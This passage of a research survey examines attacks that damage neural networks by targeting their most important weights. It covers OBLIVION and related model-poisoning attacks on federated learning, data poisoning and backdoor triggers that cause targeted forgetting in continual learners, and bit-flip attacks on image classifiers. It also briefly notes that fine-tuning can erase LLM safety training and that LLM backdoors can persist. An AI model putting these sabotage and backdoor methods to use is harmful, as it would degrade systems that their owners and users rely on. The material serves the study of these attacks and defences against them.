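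Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved much more of the old task but left the network too little freedom to learn the new one. EWC preserved the old task and still let the network learn the new one. Since the two penalties differ in how they distribute their strength across the weights, this is good evidence that the importance scores carry information about which weights matter.

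They also trained a network on ten Atari video games in turn, capping each game's score at 1, the level of human play. With ordinary training, the total score across all ten games never reached 1. With EWC, the network learned several games but scored lower than ten networks trained separately, one per game. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), which has the same title as the original paper, confirmed on shuffled and rotated digits that EWC significantly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

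### From protection to damage

With λ = 1, the EWC penalty estimates how much task A's loss rises as the weights move away from θ\*. EWC keeps this estimate low, while an attacker wants to raise it. For a given amount of movement, changing the weights with the highest Fisher scores raises it most.

An attacker could reverse the sign of the penalty instead of choosing weights from a ranking, so that moving away from θ\* lowers the training loss. The reversed penalty needs some limit. Without one, training would push the important weight in the example above towards infinity, because the penalty on it is ten times as strong as task B's pull.

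Kirkpatrick and colleagues came close to testing the attack. They trained a network on a single Atari game, added random noise to its weights and recorded the score. Equal noise on every weight did more harm than noise concentrated on the weights with low Fisher information, which supports the ranking. They then restricted the noise to weights that, by the Fisher estimate, had no effect on the output. This noise should have been harmless, but it did as much damage as the noise concentrated on low-scoring weights. They concluded that the method underestimates how much some weights matter.

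That error is worse for a defender than for an attacker. EWC leaves a weight unprotected if its score is wrongly low, whereas an attacker only needs the highest-scoring weights to be important. Kirkpatrick and colleagues didn't concentrate the noise on those weights, which would have tested this directly.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" measured how much two tasks rely on the same weights. When the tasks shuffled the pixels very differently, the important weights differed in the early layers but overlapped considerably in the layers nearest the output. An attack on task A that changed those shared weights would probably damage task B as well.

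### Federated learning and its defences

In federated learning, a server combines weight changes from many participants, called clients. Each round, the server sends the current weights to a random selection of clients. Each selected client trains on its own data and returns an update, the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. The data never leave the clients' devices, so the server usually has to evaluate clients by their updates alone.

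Averaging the updates is the standard method, known as FedAvg, and it is easy to poison. Suppose five clients propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5 to one weight. The average is 1.16, almost all of it due to the last client. Defensive aggregation rules try to limit this kind of influence:

- Trimmed-Mean drops the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end gives 0.23 here.
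- Median takes the middle value for each weight, which is 0.2.
- Multi-Krum compares whole updates, keeps those that lie closest to their neighbours, and averages them.
- AFA compares the directions of whole updates and discards those that point an unusual way.

An attacker facing these rules has to stay close to the honest updates. A network may have millions of weights, so a small permitted change spread over all of them barely moves each one. In *OBLIVION*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) therefore propose concentrating the change on the weights that matter most.

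### How OBLIVION works

OBLIVION is an addition to existing attacks. The attacker controls some of the clients and knows their data, but knows nothing about the honest clients or which aggregation rule the server uses. The compromised clients first train honestly, and the average of their updates, b, serves as an estimate of what honest clients will send. The attacker then submits

m = b + γp

where p is a harmful direction and γ says how far to go in that direction. Zhang and colleagues built on three published attacks that choose p and γ differently. Little Is Enough (LIE) shifts each weight's update by a small multiple of the spread among honest updates, so that honest clients on the other side look like the outliers. Min-Max uses the largest γ that keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum applies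 a similar limit to the sum of squared distances. For these two attacks, p points against the honest update, against its signs, or along the spread.

OBLIVION changes p. The attacker trains the current shared network on the compromised clients' data until it converges, then scores each weight w by the second derivative of the loss, ∂²L/∂w². Zhang and colleagues take this score from EWC, which approximates the same curvature with Fisher information. The attacker then ranks the weights by score and builds a priority vector that assigns α₁ to a chosen top fraction of the weights and a smaller value, α₂, to the rest.

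In the paper's example, five weights have scores of 10, 3, 8, 15 and 2. The attacker gives the top 40% of weights a priority of α₁ = 2 and the rest a priority of α₂ = 0. The two highest scores are 15 and 10, so the priorities are 2, 0, 0, 2, 0. OBLIVION multiplies the base attack's direction by these priorities, weight by weight. If the base attack would have changed every weight by −1, the new direction is −2, 0, 0, −2, 0.

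The attack then recalculates γ for the new direction. The limits in Min-Max and Min-Sum apply to the product γp, so doubling p halves γ. So when α₂ is zero, α₁ = 2 has the same effect as α₁ = 1 or 10, and the priority vector only determines which weights change.

By the curvature estimate, changing all five weights in this example by 1 raises the loss by half the sum of their scores, or 19. If only the two chosen weights change and the total length of the change stays the same, each can move by 1.58, which raises the loss by 31.25. Changing two randomly picked weights by that much would raise it by 19 on average, the same as changing all five, so the estimated gain comes entirely from choosing the right weights.

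Curvature is the right score only if the base attack moves all the weights by similar amounts. LIE moves each weight in proportion to the spread of honest clients' updates to it, so ranking weights by curvature times that spread squared would be better.

The other component of OBLIVION, dynamic smoothing, has nothing to do with importance. The server picks different clients every round, which makes the attacker's estimate of the honest update unstable. OBLIVION therefore blends each estimate with earlier ones:

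smoothed update = β × current update + (1 − β) × previous smoothed update

With β = 0.8, a current value of 5 and a previous smoothed value of 10 give a new smoothed value of 6. The attack applies the same formula to the finished malicious update. In the experiments, β was 0.7 when the server had selected more than six compromised clients, and 0.3 otherwise. With 30 clients per round and a fifth of clients compromised, about 60% of rounds would use β = 0.3, which gives more weight to history than to the current round.

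*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) offers a reason why smoothing might help. It argues that most earlier attacks coordinate their malicious updates within a round but neglect consistency between rounds, which matters because defences weaken the attack every round.

### What OBLIVION achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested three datasets, each with its own network:

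| Dataset | Task | Clients | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | handwritten characters, 62 classes | 3,400 | LeNet5, a small image network |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 500 | VGG-11, a larger image network |
| Purchase | customer records, 100 classes | 1,000 | one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons |

The attacker controlled 20% of the clients, training ran for up to 200 rounds, and the clients' data differed in make-up, as they would in practice. In most settings OBLIVION prioritised 10% of the weights. The next table gives the accuracy of the shared network in per cent, under each base attack alone and then with OBLIVION added:

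| Dataset and base attack | FedAvg | Trimmed-Mean | Multi-Krum | AFA | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, LIE | 3.5 → 2.4 | 39.3 → 30.6 | 60.2 → 58.9 | 55.7 → 48.4 | 29.8 → 22.2 |
| Purchase, Min-Max | 2.6 → 2.4 | 36.2 → 29.5 | 59.8 → 58.0 | 62.2 → 53.6 | 26.2 → 22.3 |
| Purchase, Min-Sum | 3.8 → 2.4 | 37.7 → 33.2 | 51.4 → 39.3 | 59.2 → 53.3 | 30.0 → 21.9 |
| FEMNIST, LIE | 2.6 → 2.4 | 29.0 → 19.0 | 69.0 → 29.8 | 7.0 → 5.4 | 49.5 → 22.5 |
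| FEMNIST, Min-Max | 2.6 → 2.4 | 55.4 → 53.2 | 67.8 → 55.4 | 64.2 → 56.9 | 51.4 → 48.1 |
| FEMNIST, Min-Sum | 2.6 → 2.4 | 59.6 → 56.5 | 68.2 → 62.2 | 62.4 → 55.6 | 51.8 → 43.1 |
| CIFAR-10, LIE | 11.6 → 17.9 | 57.8 → 56.0 | 61.9 → 58.6 | 59.3 → 52.9 | 54.5 → 51.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Min-Max | 16.5 → 12.0 | 58.2 → 55.8 | 59.2 → 59.0 | 63.9 → 35.3 | 52.5 → 51.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Min-Sum | 16.8 → 18.6 | 59.7 → 56.7 | 62.8 → 60.2 | 63.9 → 58.9 | 51.2 → 47.2 |

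Adding OBLIVION to the base attack lowered accuracy further in all 36 combinations that used a defensive rule. The median additional drop was about 5.5 points, and only three drops exceeded 25 points. The largest was 39.2 points, for LIE against Multi-Krum on FEMNIST, where accuracy fell from 69.0% with LIE alone to 29.8% with OBLIVION added.

Accuracy never stabilized in some networks, including every one trained with plain averaging. It rose and then kept falling, and Zhang and colleagues report the peak. The 29.8% is one of these peaks, so the 39.2 points probably understate the eventual damage.

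Those runs also match catastrophic forgetting most closely, because the network first learned something and then lost it. In most of the others, the attack was active throughout training and the network ended up somewhat less accurate, which may be due as much to failing to learn as to forgetting.

In Zhang and colleagues' own results, adding OBLIVION weakened LIE by 6.3 points and Min-Sum by 1.8 with plain averaging on CIFAR-10, although they say it strengthens the base attacks under every combination of dataset and aggregation rule. These differences don't matter much in practice, since the network was close to collapse either way and guessing scores 10% on this dataset. But they suggest that redirecting the change helps mainly when a defence restricts the attacker.

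*Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later attack, shows the same pattern more strongly. It confines existing attacks to a tiny subnetwork, with one neuron or channel in most layers. On a dataset of clothing images, confining them raised the error rate by an average of 27 points over 28 combinations of attack and aggregation rule. But when the server used plain averaging, confinement weakened a simple attack that reverses the signs of the updates, lowering the error rate from 94.3% to 66.7%.

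### Why prioritising more weights can weaken the attack

Zhang and colleagues varied the fraction of weights that OBLIVION prioritises, using Min-Max on Purchase. The table gives the shared network's accuracy in per cent:

| Weights prioritised | Trimmed-Mean | Multi-Krum | AFA | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base attack alone | 36.2 | 59.8 | 62.2 | 26.2 |
| 10% | 29.5 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 22.3 |
| 30% | 30.3 | 50.1 | 49.6 | 24.7 |
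| 50% | 37.2 | 52.3 | 56.0 | 26.0 |

At 50%, the attack on Trimmed-Mean was slightly weaker than Min-Max alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that changing more weights makes the malicious update more powerful but also easier to identify as an outlier. They argue that Trimmed-Mean and Median react sooner because both examine each weight separately.

Detection can abruptly cancel an attack. In *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024) tested LIE at different strengths on an image network that reached 88.5% accuracy without an attack. At a strength of 1, every malicious update got past the Multi-Krum defense and accuracy fell to 45.3%. At 1.5, none did, and accuracy was 87.4%.

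OBLIVION's scaling step could also explain its results more simply. If the base attack moves all weights equally and the total length of the change stays fixed, prioritising 10% of the weights lets each of them move 3.2 times as far. At 50% they move only 1.4 times as far, and at 100% the result is the base attack again. The average importance of the chosen weights also falls as the attacker includes lower-ranked ones. The benefit of prioritising should therefore shrink as more weights are chosen, even if the server detects nothing extra. This may be why the Trimmed-Mean and Median figures at 50% are so close to the base attack's.

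### How much the scores contribute

Zhang and colleagues also ran each component separately on Purchase. Averaged over the three base attacks, the accuracy lost in percentage points, beyond the base attack, was:

| Component | Trimmed-Mean | Multi-Krum | AFA | Median | All four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight prioritisation | 3.7 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Smoothing | 1.5 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
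| Both | 6.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

Smoothing, which ignores importance, contributed more on average than prioritisation, but its average depends heavily on one result. Smoothing alone made LIE 22.1 points stronger against Multi-Krum, and adding prioritisation reduced that gain to 1.3 points. Excluding LIE against Multi-Krum, the average gains are 4.1 points for prioritisation, 4.4 for smoothing and 6.8 for both. Prioritisation's gains also varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points against 6.1 for smoothing.

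Against Multi-Krum, prioritisation's three gains were only 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 points. This makes the cause of the 39.2-point result uncertain, since that result also came from LIE against Multi-Krum, though on FEMNIST. Zhang and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the components on that dataset. If the components behave there as they do on Purchase, smoothing accounts for most of the 39.2 points.

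Smoothing can also weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues say that OBLIVION beats Min-Max at every smoothing setting they tried, but with β = 0.9 against Median, it left accuracy at 28.5%, higher than the 26.2% under Min-Max alone. Their tables give one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so differences of a point or two in either direction may be noise.

A more serious gap is the lack of a random control. Prioritisation both picks the weights with high scores and concentrates the change on a small part of the network. Separating these effects would require giving the same priorities to a random 10% of the weights. The curvature estimate predicts that this would gain nothing over the base attack, but the estimate assumes the network is at a minimum of its loss and leaves out the defences, so it can't replace the experiment.

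Özfatura and colleagues ran a similar comparison for their own attack, which adds a small change to every weight, as LIE does, and a larger one to a group chosen with a score from network pruning. Random groups did about as well as the scored ones or better when the group was fairly large, but did poorly when it was very small. Özfatura and colleagues treat 0.5% of the weights as very small, while OBLIVION prioritises 10% to 30%. Their attack and score are different, so the result does not carry over directly, but it makes it plausible that some of OBLIVION's gain comes from concentrating the change on a subset of weights, regardless of which ones.

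Guo and colleagues provide a weaker kind of control. They chose their subnetwork by starting from a random neuron and following the largest connecting weights, and compared this with following the smallest. Following the largest weights did better in 41 of 56 cases. This is some evidence that the choice matters, but comparing the two extremes shows little about how either would compare with a random choice.

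### Scores that go out of date

OBLIVION's design calls for new scores whenever the attacker receives the shared network. To save time, Zhang and colleagues calculated the scores only in the first round and reused them for the rest of training. The scores therefore describe a network that the attacker trained from the starting weights on the compromised clients' data. The shared network has the same starting point but learns from many more clients, and the experiments don't show how far the two networks come to rely on the same weights.

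Later work suggests that recomputing the importance scores during the attack could help. *Maximizing Uncertainty for Federated learning via Bayesian Optimisation-based Model Poisoning* (2025) describes an attack on a few neurons in the first hidden layer, chosen by the size of their gradients. It includes a proof that, with plain averaging, choosing the neurons again each round is more effective than attacking a fixed set.

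Guo and colleagues say that attacking a fixed set of weights becomes less effective as the importance of the weights shifts, but an attacker who keeps switching targets never builds up much damage in any one place. One of their strategies is to choose new targets only when the previous round's change failed to take hold in the shared network. They tried six combinations of these strategies and reported the best result, so their main figures don't show which approach is better.

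### Reversing the penalty

Trinh (2023), in *Tailoring Attacks To Federated Continual Learning Models*, a bachelor's thesis, tried the other way of inverting EWC, which is to reward the network for moving away from its old weights. The setting was federated continual learning, in which the clients learn a sequence of tasks together. To stop the weights from running off to infinity, Trinh replaced the squared distance with its logarithm, so that malicious clients minimise

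α L_new − (1 − α) Σ λ₁ ln(λ₂ |θ_k − θ_k,old|)

L_new is the loss on the current task, and α sets the balance between learning that task and forgetting the previous one. The reward for moving a weight gets smaller as the weight moves away. Trinh describes λ₂ as controlling how quickly the reward shrinks, but ln(λ₂d) equals ln λ₂ + ln d, so λ₂ only adds a constant and has no effect on training.

The formula also leaves out the Fisher information that EWC uses to identify important weights, so its reversed EWC penalty pushes all the weights away from their old values with the same strength λ₁.

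Trinh tested the attack on 100 classes of small photographs, split into ten tasks, with 20% of clients malicious. Accuracy differed from unattacked training by an average of 12.9% when the clients used EWC, and 9.3% when they used FedWeIT, a method that shares task knowledge between clients. Simply reversing the signs of the updates did more damage, with average differences of 22.0% and 29.7%.

Trinh's strongest attack, at 24.7% and 35.2%, looked for an update that would harm all the earlier tasks at once. It used Fisher information only to reduce the number of weights in the calculation, and Trinh doesn't measure what difference this made in the thesis.

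Trinh argues that the reversed penalty would be harder to detect because the malicious clients are still partly learning the current task. In an example with five clients, the malicious client's updates pointed in nearly the same direction as the others'. However, the experiments mainly used plain averaging and did not test whether the attack would get past a defensive rule.

### Attacks on finished networks

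OBLIVION and the reversed penalty both interfere with a network during training. The later federated attacks described above also do this, and they choose their targets by weight size, gradients or pruning scores. Very little published work from 2024 to 2026 uses a continual-learning score to choose which weights to damage in a trained network.

Calculating Fisher scores is feasible for large models. Wang and colleagues used them to choose which weights to train in language and multimodal models with 2 to 14 billion weights. An attacker with write access to the weights could calculate these scores using examples of a task the model can already do, then damage the highest-scoring weights.

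Attacking a fully trained network would also test the idea more cleanly, because the network is closer to the minimum that the curvature estimate assumes, no honest clients are repairing the damage, and the attacker can directly compare the chosen weights with random ones. It could also test selectivity, which OBLIVION's experiments do not address because the attack was meant to reduce accuracy on every input.

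## Can poisoned training data cause the same forgetting?

Poisoned training data can cause the same forgetting, although the attacker has less control over the result. The attacker supplies altered examples for a task the network has not learned yet, and never writes to the weights directly. When the victim trains the network on those examples, the training changes weights that an earlier task depends on. However, some of the best-known experiments on such attacks measured errors that appear only when the input contains a trigger, which is not forgetting.

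### Why a protective penalty does not prevent it

EWC makes it costly to move important weights, but it does not forbid it. In the earlier example, the weight with a Fisher score of 10 still moved 9% of the way to its best value for the new task, which added about 0.04 to the old task's loss. The new task's loss had a curvature of 1 in that example. For a curvature of c and a Fisher score of F, still with λ = 1, the fraction of the way that the weight moves is

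c / (c + F)

If poisoned examples raise c to 10, the weight moves halfway and the old loss rises by 1.25, about thirty times as much. The victim could increase λ to compensate, but that would also limit learning from clean examples.

The penalty's pull grows with distance from the old weights, so it also has no effect on the first training step. Its importance scores can be too low for some weights that matter. An attacker with examples of the old task can measure the actual loss on that task and look for training data that raises it while keeping the penalty small.

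### Errors that need a trigger

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, attacked a small network that used EWC to learn five tasks. In one version, each task shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits differently. In the other, each task was to tell two digits apart. The attacker stamped a small grey square on 1% of the training images for some later tasks and gave those images a wrong label. The table shows accuracy on task 1 in per cent:

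| Tasks poisoned | Shuffled digits, ordinary test images | Shuffled digits, half with the square | Digit pairs, ordinary test images | Digit pairs, half with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.79 | – | 98.11 | – |
| 2 to 5 | 97.97 | 68.64 | 98.58 | 76.08 |
| 4 and 5 | 98.04 | 90.43 | 98.25 | 75.98 |
| 5 only | 98.05 | 91.36 | 96.36 | 75.13 |

On ordinary images, the network had forgotten almost nothing, losing at most 1.75 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy on the mixed test sets depends on how many images carry the square, so the attacker "controls" the amount of forgetting only by changing the test images. For shuffled digits, the figures imply that the network classified about 85% of the stamped images correctly after one poisoned task and about 39% after four.

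Umer and colleagues argue that EWC makes matters worse by preserving the false association between the square and the label. Their experiments do not test this properly, because the last task was poisoned in every case. A proper test would involve training the network on clean tasks after the poisoned ones.

Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, extended the attack to five methods and replaced the square with a faint frame that people cannot see. The attacker again altered 1% of the training data. On rotated digits, task 1 accuracy under EWC fell from 88.2% to 9.7%, while accuracy on the other four tasks changed by no more than 0.1 points. The results for the other methods were similar. But the task 1 accuracy after the attack was measured on test images that all carried the frame, except the zeros,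 and the attacker had trained the network to classify framed images as zeros. The experiment therefore shows that the backdoor was very effective, but not whether the network forgot anything about ordinary images.

### Imitating wrong labels

The simplest way to cause true forgetting is to add old images with wrong labels to the new task's data. *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (Li and Ditzler, 2022) did this to a network that learned digits, then items of clothing, then handwritten Japanese characters. When mislabelled digits made up 10% of the later data, EWC's accuracy on digits fell from 66.7% to 4.8%. Such images are easy to spot because they belong to another task and have the wrong labels.

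Their own attack keeps the labels correct and uses only images from the new task. It relies on the fact that a training step depends on the data only through the gradient. The attacker first calculates the gradient that mislabelled old images would produce, then adjusts the new images to maximise

cosine similarity (gradient from altered new images, gradient from mislabelled old images)

Both gradients are with respect to the weights. A similarity of 1 means that the altered images push the weights in exactly the direction the mislabelled ones would. The attacker may change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, and needs the current weights and examples of the old task, but not the importance scores. With 15% of the later tasks' images poisoned, accuracy in per cent changed as follows:

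| Victim's method | Digits (target) | Clothing | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 66.7 → 53.3 | 40.6 → 39.2 | 82.1 → 83.3 |
| Online EWC | 69.4 → 55.1 | 40.9 → 40.7 | 81.2 → 82.5 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 66.0 → 54.6 | 42.7 → 40.8 | 76.8 → 77.6 |

Online EWC keeps one running set of importance scores instead of a separate set for each task. The test images had no trigger, so the drop in accuracy is true forgetting, mostly of the chosen task. It is far milder than the forgetting that wrong labels cause. Li and Ditzler did not test random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from matching the gradients.

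The attack can work without the victim's weights. In Li and Ditzler's follow-up, *PACOL* (2023), the attacker can train a substitute network on a separate sample of the old task and use it to calculate the gradients. When 5% of the data in the last two of five rotated-digit tasks was poisoned, EWC's accuracy on the first task fell from 63.2% to 55.7% if the attacker had the weights. It fell to 57.5% if the attacker knew only the architecture and to 59.6% if the attacker knew neither, though the error margin for 59.6% overlaps the one for unattacked training.

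*PACOL* also reports results for a victim model that replays synthetic examples of old tasks while learning new ones. On pairs of digits, the attack with full access to the weights cut first-task accuracy from 87.1% to 65.7%, again with 5% of the data poisoned. On small colour photographs, poisoning 3% of the data lowered first-task accuracy by only 2 or 3 points, regardless of the attacker's level of access.

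### Choosing which task to erase

*Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that poisoned data can target one old task selectively. The attacker trains a separate network to generate noise for the images of the fifth and last task. During this training, the attacker simulates the victim's updates, including its EWC or Synaptic Intelligence penalty, and optimizes the noise to raise the victim's loss on the chosen task. A further loss term penalizes changes to the victim's outputs on the other old tasks.

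On shuffled digits with EWC, the final accuracies in per cent were:

| Data for task 5 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.3 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Random noise | 86.6 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 96.9 | 96.2 |
| Aimed at task 1 | 60.1 | 93.4 | 93.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Aimed at task 2 | 90.5 | 56.3 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 96.2 |

In relative terms, targeting task 1 reduced accuracy by 33% on that task and by about 1% on average over tasks 2 to 4. Random noise harmed the target task much less, so the damage must come mainly from how the noise was designed. Accuracy on the new task would also look normal to the victim.

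The extra term makes the attack more selective. When task 1 was the target, learning task 5 lowered accuracy on tasks 2 to 4 by an average of 7.2 points without the term and 2.0 points with it. With clean data, the drop was 1.3 points.

This precision requires access to the current weights and the training data for every task, and the attacker alters all the images of the new task. The results are also much weaker on pairs of digits. With EWC, the network had already forgotten most of task 1, so the attack lowered accuracy on that task only from 43.2% to 38.3%. With Synaptic Intelligence, targeting task 1 also cut accuracy on task 4 from 97.3% to 84.5% and raised it on task 3 from 30.1% to 42.4%. Han and colleagues attribute this instability to shapes that different digits share.

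### Rebuilding the old data from the network

A real attacker may have no examples of the old tasks, so *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) extracts approximate ones from the victim's network. The attacker starts with arbitrary images and adjusts them until the network confidently assigns them a chosen old label. Extra terms in the optimization objective keep the images smooth and make the network's activation statistics on them match the averages that many image networks store from training.

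The attacker then optimises noise for the new task's images so that training on them raises the loss on the rebuilt examples. Simulating all of the victim's training would take too much computation, so the attacker simulates one step at a time, without any penalty. Leaving out a penalty like EWC's doesn't change a single step from the old weights, because the penalty's gradient is zero there.

Abbasi and colleagues tested two attackers. The reckless one cares only about forgetting, while the cautious one also tries to preserve accuracy on the new task. The victims used five continual-learning methods, including EWC and Memory Aware Synapses. With 100 classes of small photographs split into ten tasks, and noise of up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the average loss on the nine earlier tasks in percentage points was:

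| Victim's method | Clean data | Random noise | Cautious attack | Reckless attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 5.2 | 12.2 | 24.7 | 29.1 |
| AFEC | 2.9 | 14.4 | 24.2 | 24.6 |
| ANCL | 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 30.4 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 1.8 | 9.6 | 22.8 | 17.9 |
| RWALK | 6.0 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 21.6 |

The optimised noise caused more forgetting than random noise in 58 of 60 comparisons across three image datasets and two noise levels. Both exceptions occurred with RWALK at the higher noise level. The attack therefore works against several importance scores, even when the attacker doesn't know which one the victim uses.

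Rebuilt examples worked about as well as real ones. Against EWC, attacks using either caused about 28 or 29 points of forgetting, while a cruder reconstruction caused 23.6. Raising λ reduced the damage slightly, but it harmed the victim's overall accuracy so much that Abbasi and colleagues rule it out as a defence.

Even the cautious attack is fairly easy to notice at this noise level. Under EWC, it reduced accuracy on the new task to 42.2%, compared with 68.3% with clean data. It also damages the old tasks as a group and isn't designed to spare any of them.

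### Poisoning the examples a network replays

Some victims protect old tasks by training a second network, called a generator, to produce imitation examples that they mix into later training. *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) describes an attack that uses this protection to cause forgetting. The attacker poisons a task while the victim is learning it, giving some images a wrong label and a trigger whose pattern depends on the image.

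The classifier learns to link the wrong labels to the triggers, so it still classifies ordinary images correctly. The generator tends to lose the varying triggers but keeps the wrong labels. During later tasks, the classifier trains on the generator's imitation images, which have wrong labels and no trigger, and starts to misclassify ordinary images. The trigger is needed only in training, so the result is true forgetting.

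Kang and colleagues checked this explanation with a trigger detector. When 90% of the generator's training images carried a varying trigger, only about 40% of its output did. When the trigger was a fixed white square, the two percentages were nearly equal.

In tests on pairs of digits, the attacker mislabelled 25% of the images and put mismatched triggers on another 15%, leaving their labels correct. Accuracy on each task was nearly 100% while the victim was learning it, then fell to around 25%. On small photographs it fell to zero. When the attacker mislabelled only 5% of the images, accuracy on past tasks stayed above 70% in one experiment but fell to 35% in another, where the attacker's substitute network had a different architecture from the victim's. That mismatch should have weakened the attack, so the effect of mislabelling so few images is uncertain.

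### Attacks with almost no access

Poisoning can do some harm without any optimisation. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025), the attacker had one task's data, with no access to the network or to other tasks, and only blurred images. When a network learned ten classes of photographs two at a time, blurring one of the two classes in the third task cut final accuracy from 62.3% to 43.8% on the earlier classes and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the later ones.

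That victim used Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises changes to the network's outputs instead of its weights. With EWC, final accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 18.2% to 14.8%. The network trained with EWC had already forgotten most of what it had learned, so the small drop is weak evidence that EWC resists the attack.

The harm to other tasks depends on the network learning the tasks in sequence. When Pawlak and colleagues trained a network on all the classes together, the same blurring barely affected the untouched classes. Storing 2,000 earlier examples and replaying them also removed almost all the harm to other tasks.

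But the attacker had to corrupt most of the chosen images. On a larger set of 100 classes, blurring 80% of the images in half of a task's classes was much less effective than blurring all of them.

### Compared with changing the weights directly

An attacker can poison training data without write access to the stored weights, but the attack works only if the victim keeps training the network. The attacker may still need read access to the weights. The most selective attack, by Han and colleagues, uses the weights and every task's data. The blurring attack uses neither, and it doesn't let the attacker choose which earlier task the network forgets.

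A poisoner also has less precise control than an attacker who edits a finished network. The attacker who edits the network chooses exactly which weights to change and by how much, and can test the result first if able to run the network. The poisoner has to predict how the victim's training will respond to the data, and that training can change every weight. These experiments measure accuracy, not changes in individual weights, so they do not show whether the damage came from changes to the weights with the highest importance scores.

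### Larger models

Most of these tests used small networks and images. The digit network that Umer and colleagues attacked has fewer than half a million weights, and the photograph classifier in *BrainWash* has about 11 million.

In language models, the closest parallel is the loss of safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this loss during later fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting, and finds that existing continual-learning methods reduce it. It also cites earlier evidence that even harmless fine-tuning data can push a model towards harmful outputs, so an attacker may not need optimised examples to erase the model's refusals. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) studies the reverse problem, in which a planted backdoor survives further training by the model's owner.

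## How few changes break an image network?

In most of the image networks that researchers have attacked, one to about twenty well-chosen changes are enough to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. The earliest attacks needed real images to choose the changes. Later ones used synthetic images, and the simplest recent attack uses only the weights. A few networks keep most of their accuracy after ten changes, and their size does not explain why.

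### The Bit-Flip Attack

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) tried to break networks that store their weights as 8-bit whole numbers. They found that flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight was enough to stop the floating-point version of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, from working. The 8-bit version was much sturdier, losing only 0.6% accuracy on ImageNet after 100 random bit flips.

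Their search for better bits uses a small batch of images and repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on the batch and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit.
2. In each layer, flip the bit with the largest gradient, run the batch again, record the loss and flip the bit back.
3. Find the layer whose flip gave the highest loss, and make that flip permanent.
4. Start again with that bit still flipped, until accuracy is low enough.

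A bit's gradient is its weight's gradient multiplied by how far the bit can move the weight. If raising a weight by one step raises the loss by 0.001, the lowest bit has a gradient of 0.001, and the top bit, which counts for −128 steps, has a gradient of −0.128. The top bit always ranks first within its weight, so the highest-ranked bits are mostly the top bits of the weights with the largest gradients. The attack flips a bit only if, according to the gradient, the flip should raise the loss.

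That prediction is crude because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a jump of 128 steps is large. The second step compensates by measuring the actual loss for one candidate per layer. ResNet-18 has about 20 layers of weights, so choosing 13 flips takes roughly 300 runs on a small batch. The attacker needs no labels because the search uses the undamaged network's outputs as the correct ones.

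On ImageNet, Rakin and colleagues reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Thirteen is the median of five runs with different images. The number of flips needed did not increase in proportion to network size. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many bits as ResNet-18 but needed 11 flips, while AlexNet, an older design with 489 million bits, needed 17.

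In VGG16, flips did much more damage in the first layer than in the last. Twenty flips in the first layer cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.06%, about the same as guessing among ten classes, while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.61%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that an early error grows as later layers process it, but caution that this may not hold for every design. In ResNets, whose shortcut connections carry signals past some layers, the search spread its flips fairly evenly across the network.

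An attacker who relies on hardware faults can flip only some bits. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) therefore limited its search to bits that faults in a particular memory chip could reach. It still reduced the accuracy of 12 networks with 8-bit weights to the level of random guessing, using between 2 and 24 flips for each. The search could also find many alternative sets of flips for the same network, so losing access to one important bit need not stop the attack. Accidental extra flips reduced the damage, because the chosen bits work in combination and another change can partly undo their effect.

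### Attacks with synthetic images

An attacker may not have access to medical or other private data, so two groups adapted the Bit-Flip Attack to work without real images. Both used batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through an image network. During training, these layers store the average and spread of the signals they receive. *BrainWash*, described in the previous section, uses the same stored values to rebuild old training data.

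Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021), in *BDFA*, start with images of random noise and give each one a random label. They then adjust the pixels, leaving the weights alone, to minimise

α Σ (‖μ − μ_stored‖² + ‖σ − σ_stored‖²) + β × classification loss

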